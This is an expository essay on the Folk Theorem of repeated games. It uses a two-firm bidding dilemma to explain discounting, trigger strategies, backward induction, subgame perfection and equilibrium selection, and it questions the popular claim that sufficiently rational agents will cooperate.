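# The Folk Theorem of repeated games and whether its idealised agents describe people

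## How can cooperation pay when the same players meet again and again?

The Folk Theorem is a family of results about people, firms or states that deal with one another repeatedly. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices in which each person's outcome depends on what the others choose. Roughly, if the parties care enough about their future dealings, cooperation can be stable even when each is purely self-interested, but so can many other arrangements, some of them bad. Writers sometimes stretch this into the more hopeful claim that agents who are rational enough and have enough resources will reach a good outcome. Judging either claim requires understanding how repetition changes the players' incentives, which a very small game can show.

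### A single meeting

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives the example of two construction firms that bid for the same municipal contracts. Each can bid high or low. If both bid high, each keeps a good margin, worth 3. If only one bids low, it wins the job and earns 5, and the other earns nothing. If both bid low, they have a price war and each earns 1. Game theorists call bidding high cooperating and bidding low defecting. The word "cooperating" implies no moral approval, since the firms cooperate with each other at the city's expense.

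| | Firm B cooperates | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell. If B bids high, A earns 5 by bidding low and 3 by bidding high. If B bids low, A earns 1 by bidding low and nothing by bidding high. A does better by defecting, or bidding low, whatever B does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. A can work this out without knowing B's plans or payoffs. B is in the same position, so both defect and earn 1 each, when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

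Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A firm that switches from (1, 1) drops to 0. At (3, 3), either firm can get 5 by bidding low, and in the two lopsided cells, the firm with 0 can get 1 by bidding low as well. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, since both firms here would do better at (3, 3).

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in the United States, ran an experiment with the game in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. Four letters stand for the payoffs: T for the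 temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), and S for the sucker's payoff, which goes to a lone cooperator (0). Any game with T > R > P > S poses the same dilemma. For repeated play, authors usually add that R must be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the two firms cannot improve on steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

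### The same two players, round after round

If the city keeps offering contracts, each round of bidding is a stage game, and the whole series is a repeated game, in which players can react to what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy is now a complete plan that gives a move for every possible history, such as "bid high unless the other firm bid low last time". A firm that undercuts its rival today may be punished in later rounds, provided that the rival can see what it did, as the simple model assumes.

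The discount factor, written δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, and in the round after that δ². The discount factor can represent patience or the chance that there is a next round at all, since a payoff that may never arrive counts only in proportion to its probability. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and when both apply, δ is the product of the two. For example, a firm that values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's and sees a 0.8 chance of another contract has a δ of 0.76. If δ is purely the chance of continuing, the players meet for 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds at δ = 1/2 and ten at δ = 0.9.

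To compare strategies, a firm has to add up an endless series of shrinking payoffs. Slantchev (2004) derives the sum in the lecture notes *Game Theory*. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth z = 1 + δ + δ² + … Multiplying by δ gives the same series without its leading 1, so z − δz = 1, and z = 1/(1 − δ). A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth 3/(1 − δ).

Suppose that both firms follow grim trigger, the harshest of the trigger strategies, which are strategies of cooperating until someone deviates and then punishing. A firm on grim trigger bids high in the first round and goes on bidding high as long as nobody has ever bid low. After a single low bid by either side, it bids low for good. If both keep to this, each earns 3/(1 − δ). If A undercuts in the first round instead, it earns 5. From then on B bids low in every round, A can do no better than bid low too, and A collects 1 per round,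 worth δ/(1 − δ) altogether. Cooperation therefore holds when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Waiting to cheat later does not help A either, because until someone defects, A faces the same choice with the same future payoffs in every round as it did in the first.

| δ | Average number of rounds | Value of cooperating for ever | Value of defecting once, then facing punishment |
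|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

With the letters in place of the numbers, the same steps give the general threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the extra payoff a cheat gains today, and the denominator is the drop from the temptation payoff to the punishment payoff that follows. Raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 10, with the other payoffs unchanged, raises the threshold from 1/2 to 7/9. S does not appear because, under grim trigger, a cheat who goes on defecting never receives the sucker's payoff.

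Grim trigger simplifies the calculations, but it would be a rash policy for anyone who sometimes makes mistakes, since one slip ends cooperation for ever. Slantchev also analyses a milder plan, in which both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then start afresh. In the bidding game a cheat gains 2 today and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so k rounds of punishment deter cheating when δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. One round is never enough, because δ is less than 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and longer punishments lower this minimum towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger.

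Tit-for-tat is simpler still. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous in the early 1980s through a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, played by computer programs that game theorists had submitted. Tit-for-tat won, and then won a second tournament against a field of 63 whose designers had all seen the first results. But in a contest of the mid-2000s that closely followed Axelrod's design, it came fourteenth out of fifty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lesson is that a strategy's success depends on which others it meets. Against tit-for-tat in the bidding game, a firm can undercut once, earn 0 in the next round as punishment, and then return to earning 3. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so the threat deters undercutting only if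 3δ ≥ 2. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a δ of at least 2/3, while grim trigger needs at least 1/2.

### When everyone knows which round is the last

All these sums assume that there is always some chance of another round. Suppose instead that both firms know the city will offer exactly ten contracts. In the tenth round neither firm can punish the other later, so both bid low, as they would if they met only once. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and since cooperating then will not change what happens in the tenth, they bid low again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Slantchev proves the strong version of this conclusion, that every Nash equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed, known length produces defection in every round, however long the game.

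This collapse depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium. If it has several, the players can use the choice of equilibrium in the last round to reward earlier cooperation. *Repeated Games* gives a two-round example where one player gets either 5 or 1 in the second round, depending on which equilibrium they play, while the other player gets the same payoff either way. The threat of losing 4 in the second round is enough to stop the first player from taking an extra 1 in the first. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't allow this kind of reward because its last round has only one equilibrium.

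John Nash had worked out most of this by 1950. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game one hundred times and found a good deal of cooperation, which they took as evidence against Nash's theory. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reprints Nash's reply. Nash conceded that constant defection is the only exact equilibrium when the game has a fixed hundred rounds. But he described a pair of grim triggers that form an equilibrium under either reading of δ, in a game "with an indeterminate stop point" or in an endless one "with interest on utility".

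Cooperation can survive when the players do not know which round will be the last, because backward induction has to start from a known last round. If the chance of another round is always δ, the game will eventually end, but the players can never know that they are in the last round, and the prospect of punishment matters as much in round five hundred as in round one. Axelrod (2000) calls this prospect the shadow of the future and argues that it gives even egoists a basis for cooperating.

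Uncertainty about the date of the last round is not quite enough to sustain cooperation, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1983 argument by Gregory Kavka that backward induction needs only an upper limit on the number of rounds, provided that both players know the limit, know that the other knows it, and so on. For example, a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will not live a thousand years cannot serve the same customer more than 10¹² times. Both would defect at the last possible sale if they reached it, so they would also defect at the one before it, and so on back to the first. The argument fails for the model with a constant δ only because that model has no upper limit and assigns some tiny probability even to a sale a thousand years from now. A more realistic δ would shrink over time, and backward induction can then start from the day when future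 sales become too unlikely to outweigh a day's gain from cheating. But the shopkeeper and customer would each have to compute that day and be sure that the other had computed it too, which is a lot to expect of ordinary people.

Critics also doubt that even perfectly rational players must follow backward induction. The argument for defecting in round nine assumes that each player expects defection in round ten. But after eight rounds of unbroken cooperation, each player has seen the other do eight times what a rational player supposedly never does, and might reasonably expect more of it. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) restores the conclusion by assuming more, that the players would still be rational and well informed about each other whatever had happened before. It grants that this implies little about ordinary, imperfect players. The unravelling is best understood as a valid deduction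 from very demanding premises.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Cooperation in the repeated game depends on the threat of punishment. Punishing can also hurt the punisher, and a player who expects the other to back down has no reason to fear the threat. Nash equilibrium does not rule out such empty threats, because it requires players' choices to be optimal only in situations that actually arise, and a threat that works is never carried out.

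In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that could arise only by mistake, so that every threat would really be carried out. To check this, even in an endless game, it is enough to confirm that no player, after any history, would gain by departing from the plan once and then returning to it.

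Grim trigger passes this test. If no one has defected, the earlier calculation shows that a player gains nothing by cheating when δ is at least 1/2. Once someone has defected, the strategy requires both players to bid low for ever. If B does so, A earns 1 by bidding low and 0 by bidding high, so A wants to carry out the punishment. The same is true of B, so each player's punishment is the best reply to the other's, which makes the threat believable.

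This no longer holds for the naive grim trigger that Slantchev considers, under which a player punishes only the other side's defections and ignores its own. If A undercuts once, B will bid low forever. Because B has cooperated so far, A's strategy is to return to bidding high, which earns A 0 in the next round, before A starts bidding low too. Bidding low at once would earn A 1 in that round and change nothing afterwards. A would therefore abandon the strategy, so the pair of strategies is not subgame-perfect, even though it leads to the same play as grim trigger as long as nobody undercuts.

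Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. Players patient enough to be deterred by the threat of retaliation are too patient to want to carry it out. If both firms follow tit-for-tat and B defects once by accident, A copies the defection in the next round while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round for ever, with A earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If A had ignored the first defection, both would have returned to earning 3 a round. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth about 26.3 to A and forgiving is worth 30. A prefers to forgive for any δ above 2/3, and below 2/3 tit-for-tat could not sustain cooperation in the first place.

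Constant defection passes Selten's test at every δ. If the other firm will bid low in every round whatever happens, bidding low is the best reply after any history, however patient the firms are and however much both would gain from cooperating.

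## What does the Folk Theorem prove?

For patient firms, then, bidding high in every round and bidding low in every round are both equilibria. Countless other patterns are equilibria too, and the Folk Theorem describes the payoffs they can yield. As Rasmusen (1992) points out, the theorem's exact statement depends on the meanings of "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium", so there are several folk theorems. All of them rely on the concepts of feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs.

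### The payoffs that could be equilibria

To compare payoffs in a repeated game with those in its stage game, theorists multiply the discounted total by 1 − δ, which gives an average per round. A firm that earns 3 in every round has a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ), so its average is 3.

Average payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces them. The bidding game has four outcomes: (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). An equal mixture of (3, 3) and (1, 1) gives (2, 2). Very patient firms can achieve this by both bidding high in one round and low in the next, or by letting a coin toss that both can see decide which they do. On a graph with A's payoff on one axis and B's on the other, the feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with the four outcomes at its corners.

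A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. It is the smallest of the player's best payoffs against each thing the others might do. A can get at most 5 if B bids high and at most 1 if B bids low, so A's minmax payoff is 1. B's is also 1.

The others may also randomise, which can push the minmax payoff lower. Suppose a player wins 1 by guessing which of two boxes an opponent has chosen. The best guess wins 1 against a definite choice, but any guess wins only 1/2 on average if the opponent chooses by tossing a coin.

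No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because the player could always do better by replying as well as possible in each round. Game theorists call payoffs individually rational if they give every player at least this minimum. A permanent price war, at (1, 1), is individually rational, so the term does not mean sensible or good.

In the bidding game, the payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational form a smaller four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). At (1, 13/3), both firms bid high in a third of the rounds, and in the rest A bids high while B undercuts it. A then averages 1 and B averages 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33. B can average 5 only if A gets 0, which A would refuse.

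### The version everyone knew

Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition could make almost any of these payoffs an equilibrium, but nobody had published a proof, hence the name "Folk Theorem." The blogger Vienneau finds an early hint in the field's founding book, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which suggested that players might keep agreements over a long series of plays to protect their records. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling also believed the folk wisdom, and argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy valuable future agreements.

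According to Sorin's *Aumann and Game Theory* (2023), the mathematician Robert Aumann first formally defined the infinitely repeated game in 1959. Aumann's theorem concerned equilibria from which no group of players can gain by deviating together. Applying the same reasoning to one player at a time gives the Folk Theorem.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin state a version with discounting. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

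The proof constructs such an equilibrium. First choose a plan of moves that produces the desired payoffs, and let every player follow it as long as everyone else does. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for ever. Suppose that the plan pays a player v in every round, that M is the most the player could get in one round by cheating, and that m is the player's minmax payoff. A cheat gets at most M once and m from then on, an average of (1 − δ)M + δm. Following the plan is at least as good when

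δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

Because v is greater than m, this fraction is less than 1, so some δ below 1 is high enough. For steady cooperation in the bidding game, the fraction is 1/2, as before. If the plan's payoffs vary from round to round, the formula changes, but the proof still works because a cheat gains in only one round, while the total loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The proof can ignore simultaneous deviations because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

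The theorem requires payoffs strictly above each player's minmax payoff, and an example in Sorin (1992), *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, shows why. Two rivals compete for a prize of 1 in each round. A third player, whose moves affect nothing, also receives 1 in one of the two ways the first rival can win. Each rival's minmax payoff is 1/2, and it is feasible for all three players to average 1/2. But for any δ below 1, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1/2 for each rival and 1/4 for the third player. To give the third player more, the rivals would have to follow a predictable pattern, and whichever rival was due to lose a round could switch moves and win it. No punishment could deter this, since both rivals are already at their minmax payoffs.

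An older version avoids the problem by dropping discounting and using only the long-run average payoff. A gain in a single round then has no effect on the average, and the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, objects that this makes the model even less like human affairs, because what happens in any finite number of rounds becomes irrelevant.

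### Making the threats believable

The equilibrium in this proof need not be subgame-perfect, because holding a cheater to the minmax payoff can hurt the punishers so much that they would not go through with it. Aumann (2005) illustrates this in *War and Peace* with a game between Rowena, who decides how to divide some money, and Colin, who can accept the division or cancel it at a cost to both.

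| | Colin accepts | Colin punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena divides evenly** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena divides greedily** | 100, 1 | 0, 0 |

If they meet once, Rowena divides greedily and Colin accepts. If they meet repeatedly, Colin can threaten to punish her for ever if she divides greedily once. Rowena then compares 100 now with 10 in every round, worth 10/(1 − δ), so the threat deters her if δ is at least 0.9. This is a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one, because once Rowena has been greedy, Colin earns 0 a round by punishing her and 1 a round by giving in.

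In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), the economist James Friedman published a theorem that avoids the difficulty by using only believable threats. If anyone deviates, the players switch to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game for ever. Each player's move is then a best reply in every round, and nothing anyone does will change later play, so nobody has a reason to stop punishing. Friedman discussed only Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but the strategies also meet Selten's standard. The theorem covers any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the stage-game equilibrium does, if δ is high enough.

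Grim trigger in the bidding game is a case of Friedman's construction, since it answers a low bid with a price war, the stage game's only equilibrium. The Academy's paper gives another example. Several identical firms sell the same product, and buyers go to whichever is cheapest. If n firms share the monopoly profit equally, any one can take nearly all of it for one round by slightly undercutting the others. After that, competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Keeping the high price is at least as profitable as undercutting if (1/n)/(1 − δ) is at least 1, that is, if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a δ of at least 1/2, and ten need at least 0.9.

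But Friedman's theorem doesn't help Colin, because the stage game's only equilibrium gives Rowena 100, and reverting to it would reward her for being greedy. In the 1970s, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, found a way to use harsher threats in games without discounting. The other players punish a deviator only long enough to cancel the gain, and anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. If Colin lets a greedy division pass, Rowena has to punish him by being greedy again. Aumann compares this to a driver who doesn't bribe a policeman because he fears the policeman will report it. The policeman refuses the bribe because he fears the driver will report him, and the driver would report him because he fears being reported for keeping quiet.

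Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that a chain of threats can break down when players discount the future. In one of their examples, the punisher loses 2 a round by holding the other player to 0. The punisher will accept this loss only under threat of a longer punishment, and whoever imposes that punishment must be threatened with a still longer one, and so on. Because discounting makes distant rounds count for so little, lengthening a punishment does not always make it much harsher.

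A simpler solution exists for two players. After any deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. Any deviation during this punishment restarts it. With this method, every feasible pair of payoffs strictly above the minmax payoffs can be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1.

Rowena and Colin can keep to even division in this way. In the punishment phase Rowena divides greedily, Colin punishes, and both earn 0. Suppose δ is 0.95. Rowena gains 90 at once from a greedy division but loses 10 in each round of the phase, so the phase must last at least 13 rounds to deter her. Colin can earn 1 by giving in at the start of the phase, but this postpones the return to 10 a round. He prefers to go through with the punishment as long as it lasts no more than 44 rounds, so any length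 from 13 to 44 rounds works.

With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to hold everyone else to the minmax payoff at once, and the theorem itself can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each choose one of two options. All three receive 1 if they all choose the same option, and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4, however close δ is to 1. In any round, there is an option that at least two players each choose with a probability of at least 1/2. The remaining player can choose it too and receive at least 1/4 on average in that round. If w is the lowest average that any subgame-perfect equilibrium yields, this player can get at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw by deviating. So w must be at least that much, and therefore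 at least 1/4.

The trouble is that all three always receive the same payoff, so the players cannot reward those who punish without rewarding the offender equally. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases with a condition called full dimensionality: the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. In the three-player game these payoffs all lie on a single line. When the condition holds, the theorem is true for any number of players, and the strategies have three phases:

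1. Everyone follows the plan that yields the desired payoffs.
2. If a player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain.
3. Everyone then moves permanently to a new plan, which gives the offender less than the original plan did and gives each punisher a small bonus, ε, above what that punisher would get as an offender.

A player who deviates in phase 2 or 3 becomes the new target, and phase 2 starts again. Punishers who shirk may gain in one round, but they lose the bonus for ever. A bonus of ε per round is worth roughly ε/(1 − δ) in total, so a bonus of 0.1 is worth 10 when δ is 0.99 and 100 when it is 0.999. Players who are patient enough will therefore carry out the punishment, however small the bonus. The offender cannot get more than the minmax payoff during phase 2, and resisting prolongs the punishment.

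All these versions assume that everyone sees every move. Later ones relax this assumption. For example, *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) proves a version for players who observe only their neighbours in a network.

### When the number of rounds is fixed

When the players know which round is last, they need a punishment that doesn't unravel from the end. The bidding game has none, because its only equilibrium already gives each firm the minmax payoff. Sorin's 1992 chapter includes a theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna for games in which each player has some stage-game equilibrium that pays more than the minmax payoff. The players follow the desired plan for most of the game, then play these better equilibria in turn for a final stretch. Nobody gains by deviating in the final stretch, because every round of it is an equilibrium. Anyone who deviates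 earlier loses the final stretch and is held to the minmax payoff until the end. The final stretch stays the same length however long the game is, so in a long game it barely affects the average payoff. In a long enough game, Nash equilibria can therefore come as close as one likes to any feasible and individually rational payoffs.

*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) gives an example that is also subgame-perfect. Its stage game has one equilibrium that pays each player 2 and two others that pay each player 1. The players can also earn 3 each from moves that are not an equilibrium. They play these moves until the last two rounds, then switch to the equilibrium worth 2. If either player deviates earlier, they play an equilibrium worth 1 for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds each player earns 28, compared with at most 20 from playing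 stage-game equilibria throughout.

Players can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds if they are slightly unsure of each other. Suppose that each firm sees a 1% chance that the other will follow grim trigger even against its own interest. With 250 rounds left and no low bid so far, undercutting earns at most 5 now and 1 in each of the remaining 249 rounds, for a total of 254. A firm could instead bid high until the other bids low. If the other is committed to grim trigger, this earns 750. If not, it earns at least 249, since the worst case is 0 in this round and 1 in each later one. The expected total is at least 0.01 × 750 + 0.99 × 249 = 254.01, which is more than undercutting earns. Two ordinary self-interested firms will therefore both bid high until fewer than 250 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that is more than 97% of the time.

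This calculation follows a proof by Fudenberg and Maskin, who also show that the result depends on the kind of stubbornness the players suspect. By changing the kind, while keeping its probability tiny, a theorist can make the payoffs of a long finite game come close to any that the infinite game allows. The approach therefore doesn't by itself predict cooperation.

Skyrms describes another approach, which goes back to Nash's remark that trigger strategies are "very nearly at equilibrium" in a game of a hundred rounds. If both firms follow grim trigger, the most profitable way for either to cheat is to undercut in the last round, which raises its total from 300 to 302. Players who ignore an average gain of 0.02 a round have no reason to depart from grim trigger.

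### An equilibrium that wastes most of the gains

The theorem applies to poor outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose the two firms bid high only in rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on, and bid low in all the others. If either firm departs from this pattern, both bid low for ever. For very patient firms the average payoff is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5 each, half what steady cooperation would bring.

Neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone. In a round when both should bid low, bidding high earns 0 instead of 1. In a round when both should bid high, undercutting gains 2, but it costs 2 in every later cooperative round, the next of which is four rounds away. The firms keep to the pattern when

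2 ≤ 2δ⁴ + 2δ⁸ + 2δ¹² + …

The right-hand side adds up to 2δ⁴/(1 − δ⁴), so the condition is δ⁴ ≥ 1/2, which means that δ is at least about 0.84. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect as well, because the punishment is the ordinary price war. The same calculation works for other intervals:

| Both firms bid high | Average payoff for very patient firms | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| In every round | 3 | 0.50 |
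| Every second round | 2 | 0.71 |
| Every fourth round | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Every tenth round | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| Every hundredth round | 1.02 | 0.993 |

Here, payoffs closer to the minmax need more patience, because the temptation to cheat in a cooperative round is always 2 and a player who cheats loses less when these rounds are rarer. Heller (2026), in *Folk theorem with perfect monitoring*, suggests that such payoffs need less patience because there is less temptation to cheat.

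The gains can also be very unequal. If the firms repeat a cycle of five rounds in which both bid high twice and B undercuts A three times, A averages 1.2 and B averages 4.2. A is hardly better off than in a price war, but if δ is close enough to 1, A still does better by accepting the cycle than by provoking a price war. Sorin notes that in a game without discounting, the players could even limit cooperation to prime-numbered rounds. Prime numbers become so rare that the long-run average payoff is the same as if the players never cooperated.

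### What can happen and what will happen

The Folk Theorem proves that certain outcomes can be equilibria, not that players will cooperate, however patient they are. Greater patience makes more of the poor equilibria possible, as the rising thresholds in the table show. Skyrms therefore calls Nash's account of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma a "how possibly" explanation.

The usual slogan, Aumann's "Repetition Enables Cooperation", obscures this. He states the Folk Theorem as the claim that a game's cooperative outcomes coincide with the equilibrium outcomes of its repeated version, but he counts as "cooperative" every possible outcome that no player can be sure of improving on alone. By this definition a permanent price war is cooperative, and so is the cycle that leaves A with 1.2.

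The theorem does not settle which equilibrium the players will choose, a problem known as equilibrium selection, or explain how they come to expect the same one. Suppose that A follows grim trigger and B follows a plan to bid high every fourth round, also with grim punishment. Each strategy belongs to an equilibrium that is more profitable than a price war. In round 1 both bid high. In round 2 A bids high and B bids low, and each regards the other's bid as a deviation. From round 3 on, both bid low forever. This would happen even if both firms were patient and well informed about the payoffs, because neither knew which plan the other was following.

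Sorin makes the same distinction between enabling cooperation and enforcing it, which he calls an altogether different requirement. In 1989 he and Aumann proved a result about enforcing cooperation, but only for two-player games in which the players' interests coincide. They also had to assume that players have limited recall of past rounds and are slightly unsure what type of player they are facing.

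## What do "rational", "self-modifying", "enough resources" and "long enough" mean?

The popular claim is far stronger than these theorems. People who make it seldom state its conditions, but a full version would be roughly that agents will cooperate if they are rational enough, can modify themselves, have enough resources and are in contact for long enough. This changes the Folk Theorem's "can" to "will", and also changes its conditions.

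| In the popular claim | In the Folk Theorem |
|---|---|
| Rational enough | Partly there: each player's strategy must be a best response to the others' actual strategies |
| Able to modify themselves | Absent |
| Well enough resourced | Taken for granted: players see every move, remember the whole history and can work out a best response |
| In contact for long enough | There as patience: the discount factor must be close enough to 1 |

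Even the last row is a loose match, because long contact and patience are different things. Suppose the two bidding firms have an even chance of another contract after each one and do not otherwise discount the future. They will meet only twice on average, yet grim trigger can sustain high bids because δ is 1/2. Two firms that know they will meet exactly ten thousand times cannot sustain high bids if each is certain that the other is self-interested, because cooperation unravels from the last round. And if each firm values next year's profit at a fifth of this year's, no equilibrium includes a high bid, even if the city offers contracts for ever. A high bid immediately costs a firm at least 1. With a δ of 0.2, earning 5 instead of 1 in every later round would be worth exactly 1 today, and no rival would accept that arrangement.

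The theorem does not include self-modification, although its players can change their behaviour as much as they like. A strategy gives a move for every possible history, so a firm that learns, forgives or retaliates is still following one strategy. Self-modification must mean something more, such as replacing the strategy itself or the preferences behind it, perhaps where others can see. "Resources" could mean memory, computing power, information or money, and having more of them need not help. In *Will AI Trade?* (2025), for example, agents with equal computing power may never settle into an equilibrium.

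Nobody can test a claim whose conditions are undefined. If two firms stay in a price war for thirty years, a defender of the claim can reply that they were not rational enough or that thirty years was not long enough, and can dismiss any other counterexample in the same way. The Folk Theorem has a milder form of this weakness, since a price war is one of its equilibria and thirty years of low bids are no evidence against it. But it does rule out some outcomes. Given the payoffs and a δ of 0.2, a lasting run of high bids would show that at least one assumption about the firms was wrong.

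"Rational" is the hardest of the four terms, because it has several established meanings and arguments often slide from one to another.

### Consistent preferences

In its weakest sense, rationality means having consistent preferences. The psychologist Colman (2003) lists the usual requirements in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*. An agent can compare any two options. An agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Adding more options does not reverse the order of X and Y. For gambles, an agent who prefers X to Y must also prefer a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% is the same in both. If an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always chooses the gamble with the highest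 average utility, or expected utility.

None of this restricts what the preferences are about. Colman quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". A firm can have consistent preferences and still not bid high, because it would rather see its rival bankrupt than earn any profit.

Some economists go further and infer preferences from choices. On this approach, picking X over Y reveals a preference for X, so people maximise utility by definition, as Colman points out. Every agent then counts as rational enough, including the firms in the thirty-year price war.

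### The best response to one's beliefs

Game theorists usually mean something more demanding by "rational". *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) defines a player as rational if he maximises his utility given his beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

In a single round of the bidding game, beliefs make no difference because bidding low is better whatever the other firm does. They matter when the game is repeated. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each firm chooses between grim trigger and bidding low in every round. Their discounted totals are as follows, with A's first.

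| | B follows grim trigger | B always bids low |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always bids low** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Neither row is better in both columns. If A thinks B will follow grim trigger with probability p, A's expected payoff is 30p + 9(1 − p) from grim trigger and 14p + 10(1 − p) from always bidding low. Grim trigger is better when p is above 1/17, or about 6%. A firm that puts the chance at 3% expects 9.63 from grim trigger and 10.12 from low bids, so it bids low even though it is patient, has consistent preferences and makes no arithmetic errors.

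This is an example of Colman's central argument. Expected utility theory can tell a person deciding alone what to choose once they have preferences and know the odds. If the result also depends on someone else's decision, they have no odds to use until they assume something about what the other person will do. Colman therefore calls expected utility maximisation "undefined without further assumptions" in such cases, apart from special ones like the single bidding round.

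### Knowing what the others will do

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, not just to what the player believes they will do. Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players would have to know for this to happen. They started from the observation that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium.

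A player usually has only a conjecture, a set of probabilities for what another player will do. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational. If one player, Colin, thinks the other, Rowena, might choose an action, that action must be a best response to her conjecture, because he knows her conjecture, her payoffs and that she is rational. The same holds for any action she thinks he might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires.

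Three players need much more. They must have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because they have learned different things. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows why weaker conditions are not enough. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails on a coin, one trying to match and the other trying not to. Matt, who cannot affect them, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In the only Nash equilibrium the coins are independent and match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But given his information, Matt conjectures that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and that the two match three times out of four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he rationally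 takes it. All three players are rational, everyone knows that they are, and at that moment each knows the others' conjectures, but the conjectures do not form an equilibrium.

Even where the conditions hold, the equilibrium may be a poor one. In another of their examples, both players get 2 if both choose C, 1 if both choose D, and nothing if they differ. In one situation they describe, Rowena and Colin are rational and each is sure that the other will choose D, so both choose D. Both predicted correctly, but each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had chosen C.

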